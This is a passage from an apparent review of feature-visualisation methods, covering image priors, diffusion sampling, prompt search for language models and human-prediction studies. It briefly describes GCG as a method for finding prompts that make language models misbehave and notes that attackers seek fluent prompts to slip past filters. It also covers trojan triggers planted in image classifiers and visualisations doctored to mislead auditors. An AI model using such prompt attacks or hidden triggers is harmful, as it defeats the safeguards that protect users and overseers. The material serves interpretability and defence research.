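Random shifts, rotations and rescalings suppress noise for a different reason. Moving a one-pixel checkerboard by one pixel turns it into its own negative, so a pattern that excites the unit at one alignment tends to suppress it at the next. Larger shapes change little under the same shift. These transformations also assume that what the unit detects doesn't depend on exact position, size or angle. That is reasonable for a unit that detects dogs, but random rotations of up to five degrees would make a unit that responded only to lines within one degree of vertical look less selective than it is.

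The choice of coordinates is also a prior, though less obviously. Optimising the strengths of waves instead of pixels changes how fast the optimiser moves in each direction, even though every image remains available and the peaks of the objective stay in place. Under plain gradient ascent, scaling up a wave's coordinate by a factor of 10 makes that wave grow 100 times as fast, because the factor enters once in the gradient and again when the coordinate is converted to pixels. If the objective has many peaks, these differences in speed can determine which one the optimiser reaches.

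Olah and colleagues were unsure whether their coordinates only saved time or also acted as a prior. Images from ordinary ascent kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, which suggests that it may just be slow. But the new coordinates reduced noise even without any other regularisation. The distinction hardly matters in practice, because everyone stops after a limited number of steps.

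These remedies worked for the networks of 2017, but Fel and colleagues report that they fail on later ones, however many disturbances are added. To find out why, they used the Fourier method to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer, then averaged the strength of each frequency across the images. The images had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. Fel and colleagues did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

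### Fixing the spectrum

Their solution, MACO (short for magnitude constrained optimisation), turns the penalty into a fixed rule. Every wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO sets all the magnitudes, r, to their average over a set of natural images such as ImageNet, and the optimiser can change only the phases, φ:

φ* = argmax over φ of E_τ[ a( τ( F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}) ) ) ]

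Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, a is the unit's activation, and E_τ is an average over random disturbances τ. MACO needs only two kinds of disturbance, cropping and added noise. It has no penalty weight to tune and optimises half as many numbers. Fel and colleagues justify the choice with experiments on human vision, which found that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

High-frequency noise can't build up in a MACO image, because the strength of the fine waves is fixed. But this also gives every image the average photograph's mixture of coarse and fine detail, whatever the unit detects. An image with most of its energy in a few frequencies would better represent a unit that responds to wire mesh, and MACO can't make one. The images can still contain repeated patterns and irrelevant material, so Fel and colleagues average the gradients over the whole run and make areas with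 small average gradients transparent.

"Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization" compared MACO with the Fourier method and with optimisation in pixels, and reported clearly better results for MACO. One of its scores measures how closely the image for a class resembles real images of that class. The paper left out methods with trained generators because a generator learns to produce natural images and would be bound to do well on such a test. The same objection applies to MACO to a lesser degree, since its spectrum comes from natural images and those of the other two methods don't. A high score therefore shows that an image looks natural, but not that it describes the unit more accurately.

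### Matching the activations of real photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, optimise an image until its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of chosen reference photographs, instead of maximising the unit's activation. For an output class, the references are random training images of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the patches of training images that activate it most.

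VITAL compares activations one channel at a time. Suppose a channel has four positions, with activations of 9, 7, 8 and 6 for the generated image and 0, 9, 1 and 0 for a photograph. VITAL sorts both lists and pairs the largest value with the largest, the second with the second, and so on. The generated image then has targets of 9, 0, 1 and 0, and the loss is the mean squared distance from them. Minimising this loss keeps the one strong response and reduces the other three. This discourages repetition because a picture with the same eye in every corner has too many high activations, unless real photographs do as well.

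Real photographs bring back the problem of the bird and its branch. Grass may accompany birds in most of the reference images, so matching their activations would put grass in the picture even if the unit ignores it. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. The score comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a unit's activation among the earlier activations that contributed to it. In an example from Görgün and colleagues, one earlier channel responded to an ear and another to the background. Only the ear channel was relevant to the unit, which detects ears, so the weighting removed the background.

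The VITAL paper compares its method with MACO, the Fourier method and DeepInversion, a method for visualising classes, on five ImageNet classifiers, two of them vision transformers. It reports better results for VITAL in visual comparisons, automatic scores and a study with human participants, but by its own account every method, including VITAL, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements. VITAL sorts activations, which discards their positions, and this may contribute to the difficulty. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to produce an image for a class, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO. An image for a hidden unit takes VITAL two to three minutes.

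Some of VITAL's success is built in, because the automatic scores include how closely the images resemble real ones, and VITAL copies the statistics of real photographs of the class. Unlike activation maximisation, VITAL produces an image that summarises photographs that excite the unit, as the network's earlier layers represent them. How well the image avoids misleading correlations depends on how accurate the relevance scores are.

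### Trained generators

Methods that optimise the input of an image generator, instead of the image itself, are among those with the strongest assumptions. The generator turns any input the optimiser produces into something that looks like a photograph, which removes the noise completely. Realistic detail is therefore poor evidence about the unit, because the generator would add it anyway. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the unit's contribution from the generator's.

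Zhou and colleagues guided a diffusion model to produce images that both activated a single feature in DINOv3 (an image model from Meta) and matched a written description of a great white shark. Across four markedly different images, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the score for matching the description rose from 4 to 41. Very different images can therefore activate a feature about equally, and a preference unrelated to the feature can determine which of them appears. The researchers added this preference on purpose, but every prior introduces some preference of this kind.

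Several recent methods search for a prompt that makes a text-to-image generator produce an image that excites the unit. DiffExplainer adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt, and DEXTER searches for actual words. Both can only produce images that some prompt describes. That may be enough for a classifier's outputs, which have names like "zebra", but many hidden features respond to shapes or textures that are hard to put into words. On a DINOv3 feature, DEXTER's best result had an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. This result is for a single feature and comes from the developers of a competing method.

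*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026) uses the same approach and presents it as free of any external data. It creates example images for a classifier's channels with FLUX.1-schnell, a text-to-image generator. The method first generates images from the class names and assigns each channel the name whose images isolate it best. It then adjusts the representation of that name, with a penalty for moving too far from it. The method doesn't need the classifier's training data, which is an advantage if those data are medical records. But the generator was trained on a huge collection of images, and the search starts from class names. If a channel detects something without a name, the search still starts from the closest class, and the penalty keeps the result near it.

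So "independent of data" is a matter of degree. The simplest methods take only a few numbers from a dataset, such as an average brightness or the correlations between three colours. MACO takes an average magnitude for every frequency, which amounts to tens of thousands of numbers. VITAL uses the activations of a whole set of photographs, and methods with a generator rely on billions of parameters fitted to other people's images. None of these methods displays a particular photograph, but the results of the later ones depend more on which photographs someone collected.

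### A maximum is the peak of a distribution

Zhou and colleagues put all these methods into one framework. Take the usual objective, s(x) − λR(x), where s is the activation and R the penalty, and define a probability distribution over images:

π(x) ∝ exp( s(x) − λR(x) )

The exponential function preserves order, so the image that maximises the objective is also the most probable image, or mode, of π. The expression is the product of exp(s(x)) and exp(−λR(x)), and the second factor acts as a prior distribution over images. Any penalty implies such a prior, even if its designer didn't intend one.

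Sampling from the prior that a penalty implies shows what the penalty assumes. If R is the sum of squared pixel values, the prior assumes that each pixel follows a bell curve, independently of the others. Its samples look like television static, unlike photographs. The penalty is useful only because researchers look at the peak and never at samples.

In high dimensions, the peak of a distribution can be very unlike its samples. A standard normal distribution in d dimensions, N(0, I), peaks at the origin, but nearly all its samples lie at a distance of about √d from there. Zhou and colleagues show that the chance of a sample falling within half that distance is at most exp(−9d/64). For a colour image with 150,528 values, that is less than one in 10^9,000. Running an imperfect optimiser many times doesn't help if every run ends near the peak, because the scatter between runs would have to be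 about as large as √d to match the samples.

Their alternative is to sample from the reweighted distribution introduced earlier, q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(βs(x)), where p is the distribution of natural images. This form comes from choosing, among all distributions with an average activation of at least m, the one closest to p. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), which is the average of log(q/p) over samples from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are the same.

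For any β ≥ 0, let q_β(x) = p(x)·exp(βs(x))/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Then for every candidate q,

0 ≤ KL(q‖q_β) = KL(q‖p) − β·E_q[s] + log Z

where E_q[s] is the average activation under q. Since that average is at least m,

KL(q‖p) ≥ βm − log Z

If we choose the β for which q_β has an average activation of exactly m, both inequalities become equalities for q_β, so no other candidate is closer to p. Dataset search approximates another candidate, the distribution of images whose activation is above a sharp cut-off. At the same average activation, that distribution can't be closer to natural images than q_β.

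A linear unit shows the difference between the peak and the samples. Let p be N(0, I) again and let s(x) = w·x, where w has length 1. Multiplying the two factors gives

exp(−‖x‖²/2 + βw·x) ∝ exp(−‖x − βw‖²/2)

so q is N(βw, I), the original distribution moved a distance β in the direction of w. With 150,528 dimensions and β = 10, the peak is 10w, which has length 10. A typical sample has a length of √(150,528 + 100), or about 388. The activation is exactly 10 at the peak and about 10, give or take 1, for a sample. The unit responds to both equally, though one is nearly blank and the other is full of static.

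However, this example also shows that the peak can be informative even though it is unrepresentative. The image 10w shows only the unit's filter, which is what someone studying the unit wants to see. In a sample, the noise is nearly 40 times as large as the filter, and it takes the average of about 1,500 samples to make the two equal in size. The peak isolates what the unit adds to the prior, while samples show what strongly activating inputs look like as a whole. With natural images as p, samples are much easier to interpret than static, but a viewer still has to compare several of them to separate the feature from the other things the generator put in the picture.

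### Sampling in practice

The diffusion model that stands in for p generates a picture by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. Zhou and colleagues' sampler, EnergyDPS, adds some work to every step:

1. Use the diffusion model to estimate the finished picture from the current noisy one.
2. Measure the feature's activation on that estimate, and compute how it would change with the noisy picture.
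3. Take the usual denoising step, then move the picture slightly in the direction that raises the activation.

EnergyDPS needs no training for each new feature. The paper calls the sampler faithful to q, but the proof covers only an ideal version, which requires a correction at each noise level that nobody knows how to compute. EnergyDPS replaces this correction with the gradient in the second step. The experiments also switch off the guidance whenever the activation passes a cap, and define activation as 30% of the feature's highest response plus 70% of its average positive response. This mixture suppressed repetitive textures, which makes it a sensible choice, but it is one more assumption that affects the image.

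For one DINOv3 feature, samples at lower activations mostly contained green, court-like surfaces and line markings. Samples at higher activations consistently contained a tennis ball, and the surroundings varied more.

For their main test, Zhou and colleagues chose 100 random features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had found in DINOv3. They made four images of each with EnergyDPS, MACO and DiffExplainer, tuned to similar activations. Four people and two AI models then looked at each set of four without knowing the method, described what the images had in common, and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. The average scores were:

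| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters put EnergyDPS first, and their descriptions agreed most for its images. The size of its lead is much less certain, because the third of the four human raters gave MACO the lowest possible score almost every time. Across all four people, EnergyDPS averages 2.88 and MACO 2.02, but excluding the third person shrinks the gap from 0.86 to 0.30. The human averages that the paper highlights cover only the first three people. They place DiffExplainer slightly ahead of MACO, but adding the fourth person reverses that order.

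The MACO baseline is also in some doubt, because the paper's appendix expands the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describes it as optimising pixels directly, whereas the published method optimises only phases. The raters didn't score real photographs, so the study doesn't show whether EnergyDPS is better than looking at a feature's top dataset examples.

More importantly, the raters judged whether four images shared a clear theme, not whether that theme was correct. Features have no official meaning to check against, and the study didn't ask anyone to predict a feature's response to new images. The automatic scores have the same weakness. When the researchers replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces, one image-quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and another from 6.78 to 6.74. Both were still higher than MACO's. A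 generator that has learned only faces is unlikely to be a good guide to features that detect candles or mesh, so these scores are weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural evidence that the model uses. Researchers first turned to priors to fix the opposite problem. If a classifier relies on a texture too faint for people to notice, unconstrained optimisation may exaggerate it until it covers the image, while a diffusion model may smooth it away. The unconstrained image may therefore be more useful for learning how a network could go wrong.

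### Text has no small steps

Feature visualisation needs a different kind of search for language models. Their input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. There is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog", so an optimiser can't add a small multiple of the gradient to a sentence. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) identifies this as the reason feature visualisation had not worked for text.

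They build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding prompts that make a language model misbehave. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist token replacements, then runs the model on a batch of them and keeps the best one. Without further constraints, this search often produces a string of unrelated fragments, the textual counterpart of a noisy image.

Thompson and colleagues therefore look for prompts that are both strongly activating and fluent, meaning that a language model assigns them high probability. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), searches for a frontier of prompts, each of which can't become more activating without becoming less fluent. A reader can follow the frontier from ordinary sentences to near-gibberish and see how much the activation rises. The method works for neurons, output logits and any direction in a layer's activations, and it can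 explore texts slightly outside the model's usual inputs.

The frontier has an advantage over most image methods because it shows results for a range of prior strengths, while they show only one. But its measure of fluency comes from a model trained on text, so it too is learned from data, like an image generator.

Later work has mostly tried to make the prompts more fluent. *ContextBench* (2025) introduces a benchmark for feature visualisation in language models, along with versions of EPO meant to do this while keeping the activation high. These versions use a language model's suggestions or have a model fill in parts of the text.

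*ADAPT* (2026) questions whether fluency is necessary. Attackers want fluent prompts partly because filters catch strange ones, but researchers studying a feature don't need to get past filters. Fluency could still help by keeping the search from getting stuck at low activations, or by ruling out prompts that activate the feature but mean nothing to a reader. *ADAPT* tested the second possibility by having three raters judge the interpretability of prompts that GCG had found for 60 features without a fluency constraint. Prompts with higher activations were easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.645, and nearly all of the most strongly activating ones made sense. The pattern was less clear at lower activations.

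If this holds up, text differs from images, where pushing the activation higher without a prior tends to give more noise. The difference may arise because the vocabulary is already a strong prior. Every token is a fragment of real language, so an optimiser can't add up thousands of invisible changes as it can with pixels. The evidence is still weak, because one of the three raters was an author and the 60 features included ten chosen for their unusually high activations.

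## Tests on ordinary images and on human readers

Tests that a visualisation can fail give better evidence than ratings of how clear it looks. Researchers have compared how a network processes visualisations and photographs, asked people to predict activations from visualisations, and planted faults in a network to see whether visualisations would expose them. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2024, and they use image classifiers that are now old.

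### Does a network process visualisations like photographs?

An optimised image for the class "cat" is supposed to show how the network recognises cats in photographs. If it does, it should activate many of the same intermediate units as photographs of cats, such as units that respond to paws. Geirhos and colleagues turned this idea into a check that needs no human judgement and applied it to Inception-V1, using images made by the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues. They visualised only output neurons, because the class each one should detect is known in advance.

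The check compares two inputs at one layer by Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the layer's activations for each input from weakest to strongest and measures how well the two rankings agree. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. For every layer, Geirhos and colleagues computed three average correlations:

- s_same, between photographs of the same class
- s_diff, between photographs of different classes
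- s_vis, between a class's visualisation and photographs of that class

They then rescaled the third by the other two:

score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

A score of 1 means the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do.

The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same result.

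Geirhos and colleagues would have accepted a mismatch in the early layers, since a visualisation need not share the fine detail of a photograph. But the low similarity scores continued into layers that Olah and colleagues describe as responding to parts of objects. In many early and middle layers, activations for cat photographs were as similar to those for pizza photographs as to those for a cat visualisation. The rise in similarity in the last layers is only limited evidence of shared processing, because optimisation directly increases the final activation. The layers just before it must therefore produce a high score for the class, regardless of how earlier layers processed the image.

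A visualisation that fails the check is a doubtful guide to how the network processes photographs, but one that passes isn't necessarily a good guide. Geirhos and colleagues compare the check to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but can't rule out a problem that only a blood test would find. A photograph of a cat would score about 1, because photographs of cats define that end of the scale, but a single photograph doesn't show which of its details affect the network or what else the cat neuron responds to.

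The idea for the check came from a demonstration that someone with access to a network can completely change its visualisations while hardly changing its behaviour on natural images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise regulators and other outside auditors not to rely on visualisations of a model that someone else trained. They recommend that researchers use visualisations to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always together with other evidence such as dataset examples, though people can manipulate those examples too.

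### A method designed to pass

The check covered one network and one recipe for making images. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, argue that a different recipe gives visualisations that the network does process naturally. Their method makes an image for an output class as follows:

1. Start from random pixels and adjust them until the classifier considers all classes about equally likely.
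2. Raise the logit of the chosen class by changing the pixels directly, without using Fourier coefficients.
3. Penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels.
4. Rescale, rotate and shift the image at random during the optimisation.

They tested these images, which they call prototypes, on 11 random ImageNet classes in two networks. For each class they averaged the activations of 100 photographs, and then measured how well other inputs matched that average. The mean rank correlations over all layers were:

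| Input compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of the class | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Prototypes matched the class average slightly better than real photographs of the class did. By a second measure, the sum of absolute differences between activations, prototypes were closer to the average than photographs were in 55 of ResNet-18's 67 layers and 150 of InceptionV1's 223. Tagade and Rumbelow also show images made with the 2017 method for three classes. Their correlations in ResNet-18 were 0.33 for "mosquito net", 0.22 for "Alaskan malamute" and 0.31 for "flute", compared with 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54 for the prototypes. The images made with the 2017 method scored lower than photographs of unrelated classes typically do, which supports the original criticism in a second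 network.

So the failure that Geirhos and colleagues found isn't inevitable. The significance of Tagade and Rumbelow's success is less clear, partly because they compared everything with an average, while Geirhos and colleagues compared photographs with one another. Applying the formula above to the averages in the table gives scores of 1.4 and 1.6, so prototypes are more typical of their class than photographs are, but that doesn't make them natural. In the earlier example of a normal distribution in many dimensions, the peak is closer to the average than almost any sample is, yet it is nearly blank.

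In the table, photographs of the same class score only 0.09 or 0.10 higher than photographs of other classes. Tagade and Rumbelow report that the unscaled values stay close together for most of the network and separate widely only near the end. Dividing by such a small gap turns small differences in correlation into large differences in score. In the original result too, a score of 0 in an early layer may reflect only a slightly lower correlation than a score of 1.

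Prototype Generation was also tuned on the measure used to test it. Tagade and Rumbelow tried 125 combinations of random transformations and kept the one whose goldfish image best matched real goldfish photographs, according to the same rank correlation. Goldfish were not among the 11 test classes, so the settings do carry over to other classes. But tuning a method on a measure will tend to raise its score, whether or not its images explain the network better. The chosen combination rotates the image by up to 180 degrees and shifts it by up to half its size. An image that has to work at every angle is unlikely to show which orientation of an object the network responds to most strongly.

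Tagade and Rumbelow provide more useful evidence in a small case study that used prototypes to predict the network's mistakes. ResNet-18's prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would recognise gowns less often on people with darker skin. They collected 50 photographs of each group from the internet. Accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people. The prototype for "mortarboard", the flat academic cap, showed a much fainter face, so they predicted that a face under the cap would make the network more likely to classify the image as "academic gown". Accuracy on mortarboards was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25.

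This is the right kind of test, because either prediction could have failed. But the first result is weak, because with 50 photographs in each group, a gap of 12.5 points is only about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. (The groups may have had a different size, since 72.5% of 50 is not a whole number.) The second gap is more convincing. Neither result shows that the prototypes were necessary, since the ImageNet training photographs also over-represent lighter-skinned people in gowns, and someone who looked through them might have made the same prediction.

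Tagade and Rumbelow accept that they have no proof that their images will be useful in general. They answer the impossibility theorems by pointing out that test sets have the same weakness, because two models can agree on every test image and differ on the next one. But a random test set allows a statistical estimate of how often a model will go wrong on similar inputs, which a single maximum does not.

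### Predicting which photograph activates a unit more

If a visualisation describes a unit, people who have seen it should be able to predict the unit's activations. As far as they knew, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) were the first to test this for units inside a network, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They tested channels of Inception-V1, visualised with the 2017 method.

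In the main experiment, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it as little as possible. Depending on the trial, these reference images were synthetic visualisations or ImageNet photographs. Between them were two new photographs, one that activated the channel extremely strongly and one that activated it extremely weakly. Participants had to pick the one that activated it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

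Participants were right in 82% of trials with synthetic reference images and 92% with natural ones. They were also more confident with natural images and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without any reference images they did little better than chance, so visualisations do carry information about a unit.

This experiment had only ten participants. In a second one, with 23 participants, accuracy was 72% with synthetic images and 91% with natural ones. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, which is how many publications present a unit, accuracy fell to about 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a natural one.

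Neither inexperience nor the choice of units explained the low scores. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than people without it. It also made little difference whether the researchers picked units at random or chose ones that Olah and colleagues had singled out as easy to interpret. This second result counters the suspicion that published visualisations are unrepresentative, at least for this task.

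A more serious objection is that the comparison favours photographs. The test images were also extremely activating photographs, so a participant could pick the one most like the natural reference images without understanding the unit. Borowski and colleagues reply that natural inputs are the right test because people mainly want to explain how networks behave on them. They add that supporters of optimisation present its not relying on natural images as an advantage, because it should isolate exactly what a unit responds to. If it did so in a way people could use, it should have helped participants in this test.

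That reply works for questions about ordinary photographs. It leaves open whether visualisations are more useful than dataset examples for unusual inputs, which this experiment didn't include. Borowski and colleagues also made every choice to favour high scores, including using photographs from opposite ends of the range, so 82% is close to the best this method could achieve.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

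If optimised images separate causes from correlates, people who have seen them should be able to predict how an activation changes when its cause disappears. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) by covering part of an image.

Each trial used two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit of Inception-V1. In one copy, a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. If the unit detects dogs' eyes and the visualisation makes this clear, the right answer is the copy in which the eyes are visible.

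Five groups of 50 people received different reference images. One group saw visualisations, another saw photographs and a third saw both. The fourth saw photographs in which everything was blurred except the most important patch, and the last group had no reference images. Two of the researchers also took the test in all five conditions:

| Reference images | Online participants | Two researchers |
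|---|---|---|
| Visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both | 67% | 68% |
| Blurred photographs | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

(The paper's abstract gives 68% for visualisations.) Every kind of reference image helped a little, and none helped the online participants significantly more than another. Simple rules that ignored the unit did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was right 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied part of the picture.

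The researchers, who had designed the task and presumably tried hard at it, scored only slightly better than the online participants, which suggests that lack of effort doesn't explain the similar scores. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that visualisations give people a better causal understanding than simpler alternatives.

This is a fair conclusion, but the experiment may have been too hard to reveal a moderate advantage. Even the blurred photographs, which showed the kind of patch that mattered, raised the score to only 66%. A square of fixed size often covers several things or only part of the relevant one. In some trials the two squares also changed the activation by similar amounts, and people tended to do worse on those. The result is therefore evidence against a causal advantage large enough to justify preferring visualisations to photographs. It doesn't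 show that visualisations fail to isolate causes, since people may be unable to recognise the causes in them.

### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Inception-V1 dates from 2014, and units in later networks might be easier to understand. A larger network can spread its features across more units, and a network that makes more human-like decisions might rely on more human-like features. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million pictures from the internet. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

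Units were no easier to understand in larger networks or in networks trained on larger datasets. Scores with natural reference images were roughly 80% for all nine networks. The researchers made no visualisations for the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to do so. For the other seven networks, visualisations gave lower scores than natural images, and networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have less helpful visualisations.

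Part of that decline may come from the visualisation method. Researchers had tuned it mainly for GoogLeNet, and Fel and colleagues later found that the images it produces for newer networks are full of high-frequency noise. The 2023 study adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each unit but kept the basic method. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples had significantly more helpful visualisations than an ordinary ResNet-50, which is consistent with noise being part of the problem. Even for that network, photographs were far more helpful than visualisations.

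The standard task uses two photographs from the extreme ends of the unit's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also used slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation. People who relied on visualisations then did little better than chance, which is the most important result for the global claim. Those who saw natural reference images also did much worse, and their scores fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The study didn't test visualisations at those levels because scores with them were already so low at the 99th.

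This test could be unfair if a unit responded to one kind of thing at the very top of its range and another kind just below, because the reference images would then illustrate the wrong behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this in the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of extreme images. This is only partial evidence against the problem, because several facets can overlap in activation without producing separate peaks. But if the reference images do miss some of a unit's facets, the low scores correctly measure how incomplete those images are.

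The impossibility theorems did not settle whether real units are hard to predict away from their maximum activation. In these two networks, people evidently do find them hard to predict, even very close to the maximum. A unit that was easy to understand from extreme photographs wasn't reliably easy on the harder ones, so a good score in the standard task doesn't show that people understand the unit's general behaviour.

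These experiments used the 2017 method, and several newer methods produce cleaner images. Raters in the 2026 comparison of EnergyDPS with MACO didn't have to predict activations, so the task with less extreme photographs would be a harder test of the new methods.

### Replacing the human readers

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could develop automatic measures that agree with human judgements. They also tried two simple measures themselves, whether a unit's activation is concentrated in one part of the image and whether the unit responds to few images, but neither predicted how well people understood a unit.

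Another approach replaces the human reader with a model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review of research into the internal workings of networks, treats this as part of a wider effort to automate the description of a model's components. A description of a component allows predictions about it, and the review notes that the success of those predictions can serve as a numerical measure of interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers now apply such automated pipelines to individual neurons, learned features and circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation together). Language models write the descriptions, and a separate stage verifies them.

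Automation makes it practical to test a description over the whole range of a unit's activations, where the human experiments were weakest. But the score for a written description then depends on both the model that wrote it and the model that used it, and a picture that a model can interpret may still confuse a person. Better measurement would show more quickly where descriptions of units fail, but it wouldn't correct them. According to the 2025 review, fully automating the current pipelines would not give satisfactory explanations of a model's behaviour.

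### Finding a planted fault

Tests on ordinary photographs favour dataset examples over visualisations. Visualisations should have the advantage when a network's faults are triggered by something that no available dataset contains, since searching the data can't reveal it. This is difficult to test because nobody has a list of a network's undiscovered faults. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by planting the faults themselves.

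They trained a ResNet-50 to give a particular wrong label whenever an image contained a certain trigger. Security researchers call such a hidden behaviour a trojan. There were 12 triggers of three types:

- Four were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a clownfish or a smiley.
- Four were visual styles applied to the whole photograph, such as wood grain or elephant skin.
- Four were ordinary objects. A fork, for example, could make the network answer "cicada".

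Casper and colleagues then applied nine methods that synthesise images or search for revealing combinations of them. For each trigger, every method produced 100 images, and the researchers kept the ten that best met that method's objective. A separate group of 100 people saw each method's results and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

Four of the nine methods were versions of feature visualisation. Two of them used Fourier coefficients, as in the 2017 recipe, and were among the least successful methods. Another, which was among the best, represented the image as the output of a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, and maximised the output neuron of the wrong label. One of the Fourier versions had the same target and was tested on the same fault, so the large difference in success came from how the two versions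 represented images. The choice of prior can therefore determine whether a visualisation reveals a fault.

The other successful methods came from research on attacks. They look for a patch that, when added to many different photographs, makes the network mislabel them. The patch must therefore change the network's answer, whereas an image made by feature visualisation only has to excite a neuron. Even so, no single method led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average, and none worked for the styles. People did best on average when they saw the images from all nine methods together, though the margin was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that each prior reveals some triggers and misses others.

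Feature visualisation looks better when compared with local explanations, which mark the important parts of a given image. Casper and colleagues tested 16 of these methods on images that already contained the trigger, and most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector did.

The benchmark is easier than finding a real fault because networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly, the researchers knew which of the 1,000 labels to visualise, and participants chose from eight options that included the correct answer. Still, 12 triggers and one questionnaire format are a narrow basis for rejecting a method, and Casper and colleagues say that failure on their benchmark may not be strong evidence that a tool lacks value. Success shows that a visualisation can expose an unknown behaviour, which is an advantage over a fixed dataset, but doesn't show how many other behaviours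 it left out.

A competition at a machine-learning conference continued this work the following year. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes its two challenges. The first was to beat the earlier record of 49% on the 12 known triggers, again with 100 people choosing from eight options. One team succeeded by training an image generator to produce misleading patches. The second was to identify four secret triggers, all ordinary objects, by any means.

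Two of the five entries identified all four. One came from the team with the record, and the other was TextCAVs, which produces no images. TextCAVs measures how sensitive a class score is to concepts given as words, and lists those that matter more to the altered network than to an ordinary one. The record-setting team also compared the two networks. Having a clean copy for comparison is a considerable advantage, and people who inspect an unfamiliar model may not have one.

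Tagade and Rumbelow entered with Prototype Generation and identified three of the four objects: the spoon that triggered "lawn mower", the carrot that triggered "drum" and the chair that triggered "coho salmon". For "punching bag", they answered "Christmas tree" instead of "potted plant".

To get that far, they had to stop maximising the logit, which tended to show the strong, ordinary features of a class and obscure weaker ones such as the triggers. They instead used an objective based on cosine similarity and optimised for a varied set of images, but the tendency was still visible. They warn that the method may be hard to use for this purpose when a network has learned many natural features for the class. This is a practical case of the problem of facets, since the best image for "drum" is likely to show a drum even if the network also classifies images of carrots as "drum".

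The competition report finds that at least one method has worked for every pasted picture and every ordinary object, but the styles remain undiscovered. A style affects the whole image, and participants may find it hard to recognise in a synthetic picture or to match to one of the options. Either way, failing to see a fault in a set of visualisations is poor evidence that the network has none.

In the original benchmark, Casper, Li and colleagues also tested whether images of neurons inside the network would reveal the triggers. For each wrong label, they doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer in turn and picked the ten that raised the label's score most. Images of those ten neurons were less helpful than images of the output neuron, and many showed things that had little to do with the trigger. The researchers' main explanation is that a network usually recognises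 something like a fork through a pattern of activation across several neurons, which images of individual neurons would not show.

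## Single neurons, directions and learned features

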